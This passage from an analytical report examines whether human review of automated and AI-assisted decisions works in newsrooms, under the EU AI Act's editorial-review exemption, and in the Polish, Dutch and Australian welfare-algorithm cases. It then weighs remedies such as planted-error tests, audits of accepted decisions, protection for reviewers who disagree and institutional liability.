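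Funding plausibly explains the pattern, since traders will pay Reuters to get a company's results a few seconds earlier, while few Guardian readers would notice the difference. But with only three organisations, we can't separate the effects of funding and editorial values, because an outlet's values affect who is willing to pay for it. Funding also seems to predict what these organisations use AI for better than human checking does. Reuters journalists still verify everything, even though Reuters has the strongest reason to hurry.

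Advertising is a poor explanation for most of the failures in this section, though it may explain a front page full of celebrities. VG and Bergens Tidende belong to a commercial group, and both have people check AI's suggestions. Politico built Report-Builder for paying subscribers, so it wasn't trying to attract clicks. The Mississippi Free Press is a non-profit, and a fake author still fooled it. A desire to move quickly fits the Politico case better, and publishers can have that desire however they are funded.

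### The argument that speed is the danger

Stenbom Swedling argues in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* that the danger of automation comes from newsrooms adopting it under an industrial value system, in which speed and optimisation consistently outweigh human expertise, editorial independence and public value.

Stenbom Swedling imagines two newsrooms that use AI agents to cover company earnings. In the first, the agents collect the filings, write the articles and publish them immediately, and journalists are there mainly to take responsibility if something goes wrong. In the second, the agents still write basic reports, but they also flag unusual patterns and suggest connections to wider events. Reporters decide which of these matter, interview people and investigate. The software may be equally good in both newsrooms, and both can truthfully say that humans are involved.

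The essay claims that much of the industry is drifting towards the first version while believing it is building the second. Managers design the work around machines' strengths, such as speed and scale, and then fit people in. This is difficult to undo once the systems are built.

The essay has little direct evidence for this claim about the industry, though the popularity of time saved as a measure is consistent with it. Bergens Tidende looks more like a counterexample, because it uses AI to save time but reporters still write the stories and judge whether the summaries capture the point. Speed can also be a public value. A newsroom that insisted on a long review could fail its readers by publishing a storm warning too late.

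Stenbom Swedling is more convincing about the limits of review. If an AI system writes a different version of the news for each reader, no editor can read them all. An editor could check the underlying facts and sample some versions, but she couldn't approve what each person sees, so keeping her "in the loop" may do little except give people someone to blame.

The essay argues that refusing to use AI wouldn't solve the problem either, because journalism made only by people could become an expensive product for affluent readers. This depends on how much AI lowers the cost of news, but it's a fair reply to anyone who thinks the choice is between careful human journalism for everybody and careless automation.

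### When a reviewed article needs no label

The EU requires editorial review of AI-written news that is published without disclosing the use of AI. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text on matters of public interest must disclose this when they publish it. They are exempt if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. An AI-written summary of a newspaper's article about a town council decision would therefore need a label if nobody had checked it, but not if the editor-in-chief had.

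There is a good case for exempting AI-generated text from labelling when an editor reviews it and takes responsibility for it. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that this responsibility is also legal, so a reader defamed by an article can hold someone liable whether or not a machine wrote the first draft. The exception also gives publishers that dislike labels a reason to review their text properly.

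AI labels may omit what readers most want to know. Schori told CJR that most people don't much care which tools a newsroom uses, but want to know whether a journalist makes the bigger decisions and who is responsible. The Sahan Journal, a non-profit newsroom in Minnesota, found that readers reacted more negatively when it mentioned AI without explaining how and why it had used it. A label without that explanation might therefore put readers off a carefully checked article.

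The European Commission (2026) tried to settle what counts as review in guidelines published in July. Reviewers must deliberately examine the substance of the text, with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval" are not enough. Review by another AI system isn't enough either, so the second model at VG wouldn't qualify by itself. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

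This is a demanding definition, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But the definition sets no minimum review time, and Bergens Tidende shows why it would be hard to set one. (Norway isn't in the EU, but a Danish newspaper might work the same way.) A reporter who spends a few seconds on a summary of her own story may know enough to judge it, while someone else who spent the same time would be giving it cursory approval. An inspector with a log of review times couldn't tell the two apart without knowing who did the checking.

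Publishers also have a reason to count a glance as a review. Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-written summaries a day. Reviewing each for four minutes takes more than 13 hours of staff time, while glancing at each for ten seconds takes about 33 minutes. Readers see no label in either case, so they can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a person checked it, or the publisher broke the labeling rule.

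Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television and took part in the working groups on the EU's labelling code, is sceptical about how the exception will work in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute. She worries more about ordinary working habits than deliberate evasion. A tired editor may believe she has reviewed a story when she has only read it and found it plausible, much as Shaw and Nave's participants felt confident about the chatbot's wrong answers.

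The rule also covers only text published to a fairly large number of people. The Commission says this excludes, for example, a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. Report-Builder produced reports at individual subscribers' request, so in the EU it would probably have needed neither an editor nor a label under Article 50(4), although the Act's other transparency rules might have applied.

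## Whether the problem disappears without a profit motive: public agencies

Insurers and publishers usually have owners who want a return, so commercial pressure could explain cases where their reviewers check too little. But if caseworkers in public agencies also approve whatever the software produces when nobody profits from it, that pressure can't be the only cause. In the 2010s, Poland used software to decide which unemployed people could get help, the Netherlands used it to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefits, and Australia used it to claim back welfare payments. The software was simple by today's standards, but courts, inquiries and researchers have since revealed much about how it worked.

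### Why overloaded officials accept the computer's answer

The political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called judges, teachers and social workers street-level bureaucrats, also explained why they often fall short of their own ideals. In his account, they rarely have enough time or money for everyone they are supposed to help, and hiring more of them brings only brief relief, because better service attracts more people. Most clients can't go elsewhere, so bad service doesn't drive them away. To cope, officials ration their attention by making people wait, sorting them into types, following routines and saving their effort for a few cases. Lipsky thought these routines, added together, become the policy the public actually gets.

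Suppose software at a job centre assigns each person a category, and a caseworker has to do extra paperwork to change it. Like the airline's reviewer, she falls behind each time she changes one. If she thinks six of the day's categories are wrong, she will probably correct the worst one or two, even if she cares about all six and her employer gains nothing from the errors.

Lipsky's account therefore predicts that officials will give only token review when disagreeing takes time they don't have, and that they will use their discretion more freely when doing so is easy.

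### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used such software from 2014 to 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared its formula with the law it was supposed to apply. The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from a person's record, and a caseworker entered the answers to 16 more questions during an interview. It then added up points and recommended one of three profiles:

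| Profile | Access to help |
|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs, if funds allowed |
| III | No regular programmes, and special ones that were hardly available |

Caseworkers had the final say but corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* put the rate lower, at just under 1%.

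In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, though the profiles might still have been good. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the software, which made agreeing quicker and safer.

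Of the three cases, the job centres provide the clearest evidence that token review doesn't require a profit motive. They were public bodies, and the pressure came from caseloads and fear of blame.

Even a caseworker with plenty of time would have had trouble deciding which profiles were wrong. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the labour ministry adjusted the formula until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. It didn't base the profiles on any statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work.

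The ministry did this because money was short. In 2011, about 90% of registered unemployed people belonged to groups the law treated as priorities, but fewer than 13 in 100 received help from one of these programmes. If 13 places were shared among the 60 people in profile II, each person had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting one. A caseworker could give someone that chance by moving them from profile III to profile II, but this didn't increase the number of places.

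The ministry later changed the formula's target to 15–70–15 without telling the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. That is more than twice the share affected by all the caseworkers' corrections.

The case for a common formula was reasonable. Local offices had used different criteria to distribute scarce help, and the ministry reported that the software made their decisions much more uniform. But some of the formula's criteria were hard to defend. People gained credit for being willing to work without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. They also lost credit for registering to get health insurance, which was their legal right.

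Poland's audit office found that the scoring could discriminate. The scoring treated women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people couldn't appeal against their profile.

People outside the job centres stopped the system. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court to get the questions and scoring rules, and published them. The country's human rights commissioner then challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that it was unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than a law passed by parliament, specified what personal data it used. The government could have tried to fix this by amending the law, but it scrapped the system in 2019.

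### What Dutch officials were told

Dutch parents can claim back between a third and 96% of their childcare costs, depending on income. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family that received too much has to repay the difference.

From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a model to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a child's home and the daycare centre. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, according to a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

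The tax authority confirmed to the regulator in writing that the staff didn't know why the model had selected an application. But the staff could see the applicant's nationality. This had a proper use, because some foreigners need a residence permit to qualify. However, from at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model also treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. An official who saw a high score and a foreign nationality might take them as two separate reasons for suspicion, without knowing that the nationality had contributed to the score.

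These reviewers were better placed than the recruiters in the European hiring experiment because they could phone the parent or ask for documents. We would need to know how many of the selected parents they cleared to judge how far they deferred to the model. Their review was dangerous because of what they had to do when they found a mistake.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes rules that let the tax authority take back everything a family had received over a missing signature or a late payment to the daycare centre. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If such a parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. It used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. This is the kind of rationing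 Lipsky described, except that managers had made the shortcut official policy.

Politicians wanted the authority to be tough on fraud, and it also had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. If a fraud team cost €2 million a year but real fraudsters owed only €1.2 million, the team would have to collect another €800,000 from people who made honest mistakes or did nothing wrong to break even. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

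The model had a more benign purpose. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that it was meant to catch errors early, so that families wouldn't face large repayments at the end of the year. According to the regulator, the immediate effects of a high score were a delayed payment and often a request for documents. Amnesty International describes suspended benefits and, for those whom officials then labelled fraudsters, debts of tens of thousands of euros. Both accounts can be right, since these more serious consequences could follow the initial delay.

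The model also can't explain most of the scandal. *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (NL Times, 2021) reports that it was in use from April 2013 to July 2020. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff fewer than 9,000, but 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. Officials started many investigations themselves. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". In these cases, the discrimination came from the people whom oversight rules rely on to prevent it.

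Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they couldn't defend themselves. One of the earliest warnings came from a daycare centre in Almere, which noticed that half its parents had lost their benefits and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. An official looking at one file could not see that pattern. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the centre and a childminding agency alerted the regulator.

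The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story. But the cabinet resigned only after a parliamentary inquiry, in January 2021. It had already promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher.

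### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government largely removed the human reviewer. The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office, which it spread evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while claiming benefits, and the government asks her to repay benefits.

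An official who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake immediately. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Requiring an official to examine each debt would also have limited the damage, because the department could have raised only as many debts as its officials had time to check.

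But reviewers would have helped only if they were free to reject the averaging. The method was inaccurate and unlawful, so an official told just to check the arithmetic would have approved the same debts.

Officials elsewhere in government noticed the legal problem, but the government went ahead anyway. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015, before the scheme began. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that later went to cabinet was misleading.

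Appeals spared some people from paying but did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the government kept using it. The software continued to make the same calculation for other people.

Outside watchdogs didn't stop Robodebt either. The Royal Commission criticised the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and it conceded a test case in the Federal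 Court.

The scheme denied people a lawful decision and made many of them prove that they didn't owe money. The inquiry heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Officials who protect people

Public servants also use their discretion to help people, and an override rate can miss this. Some Polish caseworkers got the profile they wanted by choosing different answers on the questionnaire. When they asked about a person's main obstacle to finding work, they had to fit the reply into one of 22 set answers, which left plenty of room for interpretation. They had to explain overriding the result, but not picking a more favourable answer.

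This is what Lipsky's account would predict, and it means that the figure of less than 4% understates caseworkers' influence. It's a poor safeguard, though, because the help depends on whether a caseworker likes the person in front of her. The official record also shows the caseworker agreeing with the software, so nobody learns that the formula is faulty.

The evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, resisted faulty risk scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who, despite having little time, did extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted their decisions. It also describes a simple tool that kept caseworkers' judgement central and led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

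*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, also considers working conditions. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. In Poland, public policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all affected how well caseworkers could oversee the system. This account fits the difference between Allegheny County and the Polish job centres better than a general claim that people can or can't supervise algorithms.

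### How public pressure differs from commercial pressure

| | Netherlands | Poland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Political demand to fight fraud, and a need to cover its cost | Scarce funds, lack of time and fear of supervisors | Budget savings |
| Reviewer's role | Checked files without knowing why the model chose them | Could change the profile but had to justify it | Largely removed |
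| Rights at stake | Non-discrimination and due process | Access to help, privacy and non-discrimination | Lawful decisions and due process |
| Who stopped it | Childcare providers, journalists and parliament | Campaigners, the human rights commissioner and a court | Legal challenges and public criticism |
| Years in use | 2013–2020 | 2014–2019 | 2015–2019 |

Two of these governments had financial aims like an insurer's. Australia wanted savings, and the Dutch authority had to recover its costs. These cases show that public ownership doesn't remove financial pressure, but they don't show that token review happens without it. Poland is the better test because the ministry was dividing up a limited budget, so a caseworker who put someone in profile III mostly left more for somebody else.

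Unlike an insurer, a job centre may have to pay for careful review by cutting the help it offers, so a remedy would have to work differently there.

It is also harder to leave a public agency than a company. A Medicare Advantage member can change insurers, but a Dutch parent can't choose another tax authority, and the chairman of the Dutch regulator said this made the violations worse. But voters, courts and auditors can hold a government to account in ways that don't apply to most companies. A Polish court ordered the ministry to disclose its formula because the formula determined how the state distributed public services, while UnitedHealth's records on nH Predict may never become public.

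This kind of accountability worked slowly, since each system ran for at least four years. It also did not resolve the problem in the Netherlands, where in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

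## Whether redesigned review or institutional controls would do better

The Dutch commission wanted agencies to stop profiling people for fraud. Many researchers and regulators would rather keep such systems and give the reviewers better working conditions. Almost everyone wants reviewers to have enough time and training, but they disagree about what an institution may do before anyone knows whether its reviewers catch errors. People who want to improve review generally let the institution use the system and fix weaknesses as it goes. Green would make it wait until it has evidence and the public has agreed.

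### What reviewers need

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an institution has to give the job to particular people, train them and fit them into its structure. In their hiring example, they found two people formally in charge of oversight, each of whom might have left it to the other.

They divide the job into monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, a reviewer needs to get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be practical. A job description can easily overlook the burden of intervening, such as the paperwork that put the airline's reviewer behind whenever she disagreed.

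They also list three things "effective" oversight might mean, from easiest to hardest to achieve: a person can take over when the system fails, a person can catch its errors, or a person and the system together do better than either would alone. A hospital could meet the first standard even if its doctors made an AI tool's diagnoses worse.

Motivating reviewers is harder than training them. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants designed their own screens. Some left out the "accept" button beside each test so that they wouldn't regrade everything. They also added ways to find students just below the pass mark, where checking felt most worthwhile. The researchers derived 12 design considerations from the workshops and research on job design, but they didn't test whether the new screens help people catch more errors.

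The evidence on specific changes is mixed. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. But in a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

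Green expects some improvement from this kind of work, but he points out that oversight policies lack a clear measure of success, because staff are meant to follow the algorithm for consistency and depart from it for flexibility. An agency that hasn't decided how much of each it wants can't tell whether overriding the algorithm in one case in ten is too much or too little.

### Green's two stages

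Under Green's proposal, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in writing. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. That trust depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and on openness about the code and data.

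| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and the algorithm to work together must also show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the practitioners who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. He would presume that review doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before deployment.

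In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report to the City Council on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule responds to them.

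These rules would have required Poland's labour ministry to publish its scoring rules before using them, instead of after a lawsuit, and to show that caseworkers could correct a wrong profile.

The experiments are the weaker part of the plan, because a caseworker may catch errors in a laboratory that she would approve under pressure at work. Monitoring after adoption therefore probably matters more than testing beforehand.

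Green's proposal also covers only government. The public doesn't vote on an airline's claims software, so controls on companies have to come from regulators, courts or enforceable contracts, such as the one Politico's journalists used.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

The most direct way to find out whether review works is to slip cases with known mistakes into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she corrects. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of privacy regulators, recommends this method, which it calls "secret shopping", in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The EDPS describes software that already tests baggage screeners this way. It inserts fictional threats into their X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells them whether they caught each one.

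Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor way to find out. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. The participants were often highly confident while missing the faults.

Suppose the airline takes 200 old claims that experts have already settled and shows its reviewers the wrong decision on each, with 100 wrong payments and 100 wrong refusals. It cancels any planted decision before it reaches a passenger. The number of cases matters because a small test can mislead by luck. If reviewers correct a share p of n planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

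1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For reviewers who correct half of the planted errors, this gives:

| Planted errors of one kind | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

Twenty cases are too few to show much, but about 100 wrong payments and 100 wrong refusals give a usable estimate. If the reviewers correct 54 of the wrong payments and 18 of the wrong refusals, the gap is 36 percentage points, give or take 12, so the airline can be confident that its reviewers favour it. The airline would need nearly 400 cases of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point gap, such as between correction rates of 50% and 60%.

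The test isn't very expensive. If four reviewers handle 240 claims a day between them and one claim in 50 is planted, it takes about two months. At eight minutes a claim, the 200 cases take a little over three days of one reviewer's time, or about €1,000 at the earlier rate of €300 a day, plus the cost of preparing them. But each reviewer would see only about 25 errors of each kind, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points, too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

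The airline should also include claims where the AI's decision was correct, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

Managers can game tests like this by warning staff that a test is under way, or by planting crude mistakes that anyone would notice. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, especially if people invented them and the AI's real errors look different. It would help to reuse errors the system has actually made and to let someone outside the company choose them.

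The method also needs a known right answer, so it doesn't suit predictions. A bank can plant an out-of-date salary in a loan file, but it can't plant a wrong forecast of who will repay. A newspaper can test whether its editors catch an invented quotation in a draft, but no single planted error would test whether they have neglected to cover the hospital board for a year.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether planting errors improves AI-assisted decisions about jobs, benefits or insurance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports a similar gap at leading AI developers, where outside testers have planted failures to see what the AI monitors miss, but nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors pass on. The nearest evidence is Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which a bonus combined with immediate feedback, like that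 given to X-ray screeners, led people to reject more wrong advice.

### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing decisions to override, because override records can expose reviewers who act on their own prejudices. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the British regulator ICO expects institutions to log each override with the reasons for it, and to have a way of redoing the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

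But a log of overrides can't show the errors reviewers let through. In the earlier example, the airline's AI made 200 errors and its reviewers corrected 72. An auditor who read only the overrides would find only justified corrections. The other 128 errors, 82 of them wrong refusals, are among the decisions the reviewers accepted.

Finding the errors that reviewers missed takes a lot of checking. Suppose the 200 errors came from 4,000 claims, and the reviewers overturned no correct decisions. They would then have accepted the AI's decision on 3,928 claims. A 10% sample of these, the EDPS checklist's example rate, would contain about 13 errors, roughly eight wrong refusals and five wrong payments. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The auditor could sample refusals more heavily, or use planted errors to measure the bias and the sample to see what the AI's real errors look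 like.

An audit that only counts how often people agree with a tool is even less informative. The EDPS reports that outside auditors of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of the recommendations were wrong.

### Checking patterns across many decisions

Some failures, such as the racial bias in the American résumé experiment, become visible only when someone examines many decisions together. According to Mondaq, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review those decisions for bias every month.

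A month may be long enough for a large employer but not for a small one. In the earlier case, an AI's grades reduced the share of women whom recruiters picked from 52% to 47%. Detecting a shift of that size with reasonable confidence takes nearly 1,600 choices made with the AI and as many without it. A company that fills 50 jobs a year would never make enough choices, so a regulator or the software's vendor would have to combine results from many employers.

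Pattern checks are also the best way to protect public values, because they can detect what an institution leaves out. A newspaper could count how many stories it ran each quarter about the council, the schools and the hospital. But somebody has to choose what to count, and a publisher that cares mainly about clicks may not want to count those stories.

### Protecting reviewers who disagree

The Global Privacy Assembly recommends judging reviewers by whether they did the job diligently, whatever the outcome. A recruiter who had good reasons to hire the lower-graded applicant would then not be faulted if the hire turned out badly. The regulators also want reviewers to be able to act without fear of repercussions, and suggest a whistle-blowing procedure.

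Protecting reviewers from their own managers may not be enough. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A rule that protected only caseworkers would have left those managers with the same reason to interfere.

Auditing overrides can work against protecting them, since a reviewer who knows that someone will examine every override may stop making them. Examining a random sample of acceptances just as closely would remove much of the extra risk of disagreeing. It would also give reviewers a reason to think before they click "accept".

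### Who pays the checker

Performance targets can undermine review even where staff have the power to object. According to the EDPS, employees formally responsible for checking Robodebt notices passed many without proper review, partly because their targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. An obvious remedy is to move reviewers out of the department that gains from their decisions, and to stop paying them or their employer according to the money they save.

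The best evidence for changing who does the checking and what they gain from it comes from a trial of pollution audits, not AI. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants to give auditors a reason to report accurately. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

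This is strong evidence that a checker's incentives can change outcomes for the public as well as the contents of the reports. The corrupted auditors were already outsiders, so using outside auditors does not by itself prevent corruption. An insurer that hires a consultancy to test its reviewers, and can replace it the next year, has much the same arrangement as the plants had.

The result may not carry over fully. Inspectors can remeasure a chimney's emissions, whereas an auditor who thinks an insurer wrongly ended someone's nursing care has to defend a medical judgement. The reform aimed to reward accuracy as well as curb the conflict of interest, so we can't assume that cutting the financial tie alone would have been enough.

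There seems to be no trial showing that override audits, pattern checks or protection of dissenting staff improve AI-assisted decisions. This partly reflects what researchers study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

### Making the institution liable

Green wants agency leaders to answer for the decision to adopt an algorithm. After a wrongful arrest, for example, the first question would be why the police bought the software. He doesn't think front-line staff should be immune, but he says leaders who introduce a flawed system without evidence that people can oversee it shouldn't be able to blame staff for failing at oversight they should never have been assigned.

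Liability changes an institution's behaviour only if someone finds the errors. In the earlier example, finding and correcting a wrong refusal cost the airline €400, including the compensation. Leaving the refusal alone is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds €400 divided by the chance of getting caught. If only one wrongly refused passenger in ten pursues a claim, the penalty must exceed €4,000. If outside audits raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty above €800 would be enough.

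Penalties can also be too high. If the airline lost €40,000 for each wrong refusal that was exposed, and one in ten were exposed, it would save money by paying every €250 claim with more than about a 6% chance of being valid. Passengers would pay for the invalid claims through higher fares. So it's usually better to raise the chance of discovery than to rely on very large fines.

Fines work less well on public agencies because the money comes from the public, as it did when the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority. Ordering an agency to stop using a system, or requiring an official to explain its use to parliament, may have more effect.

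### Cost, delay and public approval

Careful controls delay good systems as well as bad ones. The risk score in Grimon and Mills's trial kept some children out of hospital, so a year's wait for approval would have meant more children in hospital. But nobody knew about this benefit before the trial. An agency can reduce the conflict between avoiding delay and testing first by introducing a tool for a random half of its cases, so that some people get any benefit early while the agency gathers evidence. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It also argued that institutions shouldn't use a system in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its biases.

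Public approval has different problems. Green concedes that getting the public to participate properly remains an open challenge. A vendor can send a well-prepared representative to every council meeting, while the people the software will affect may not know about the meetings. The public may also want something unjust. Dutch politicians were responding to a demand for toughness on fraud, and a majority of the public might well have approved the childcare benefits model. Approval is therefore a better safeguard for public values than for the rights of an unpopular minority, who also need courts and outright prohibitions.

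The value of approval also depends on the quality of the information behind it. Australia's cabinet received a misleading proposal for Robodebt, and Poland's ministry later changed its formula without telling anyone. The EDPS checklist says institutions should re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system. A rule on public approval would similarly need to make agencies seek approval again when they change something important.

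### If the institution's aims stay the same

Suppose the airline still wants to pay as little compensation as it legally can. Training its reviewers to notice more errors would then, as in the earlier example, help the airline more than its passengers. Other measures depend heavily on who controls them:

| Measure | If the airline controls it | If an outsider controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | It can plant mainly wrong payments | A regulator can plant as many wrong refusals |
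| Audits of decisions | It can examine only the decisions that cost it money | An auditor can sample refusals that nobody contested |
| Pattern checks | It can choose flattering figures | A regulator can require the same figures from every airline |
| Protection for staff | It can promise not to punish overrides and still promote the fastest reviewers | A tribunal can reverse a dismissal, but will rarely notice a missed promotion |

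Measurement alone doesn't fix this, because an airline that gains from wrong refusals has no reason to reward reviewers for finding them. Liability gives the airline a reason if outsiders find enough of the errors. Similarly, Scroll's cap on AI-assisted drafts lasts only as long as its managers want it, whereas Politico's journalists could enforce their contract against management's wishes.

In an underfunded job centre, by contrast, outside tests could show that caseworkers approve wrong profiles because they have no time, but wouldn't provide the money for more caseworkers. Green's public stage may do more good here than penalties, because it would force the government to explain openly who goes without help and let voters object.

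Journalism is the hardest case because outside control can threaten the fundamental right to a free press. A regulator can reasonably ask whether an editor checked an AI-written article. But if it could also decide which stories belong on the front page, the government would gain power over the press. Much of the pressure to cover the hospital board therefore has to come from the publisher's own journalists, owners and readers.
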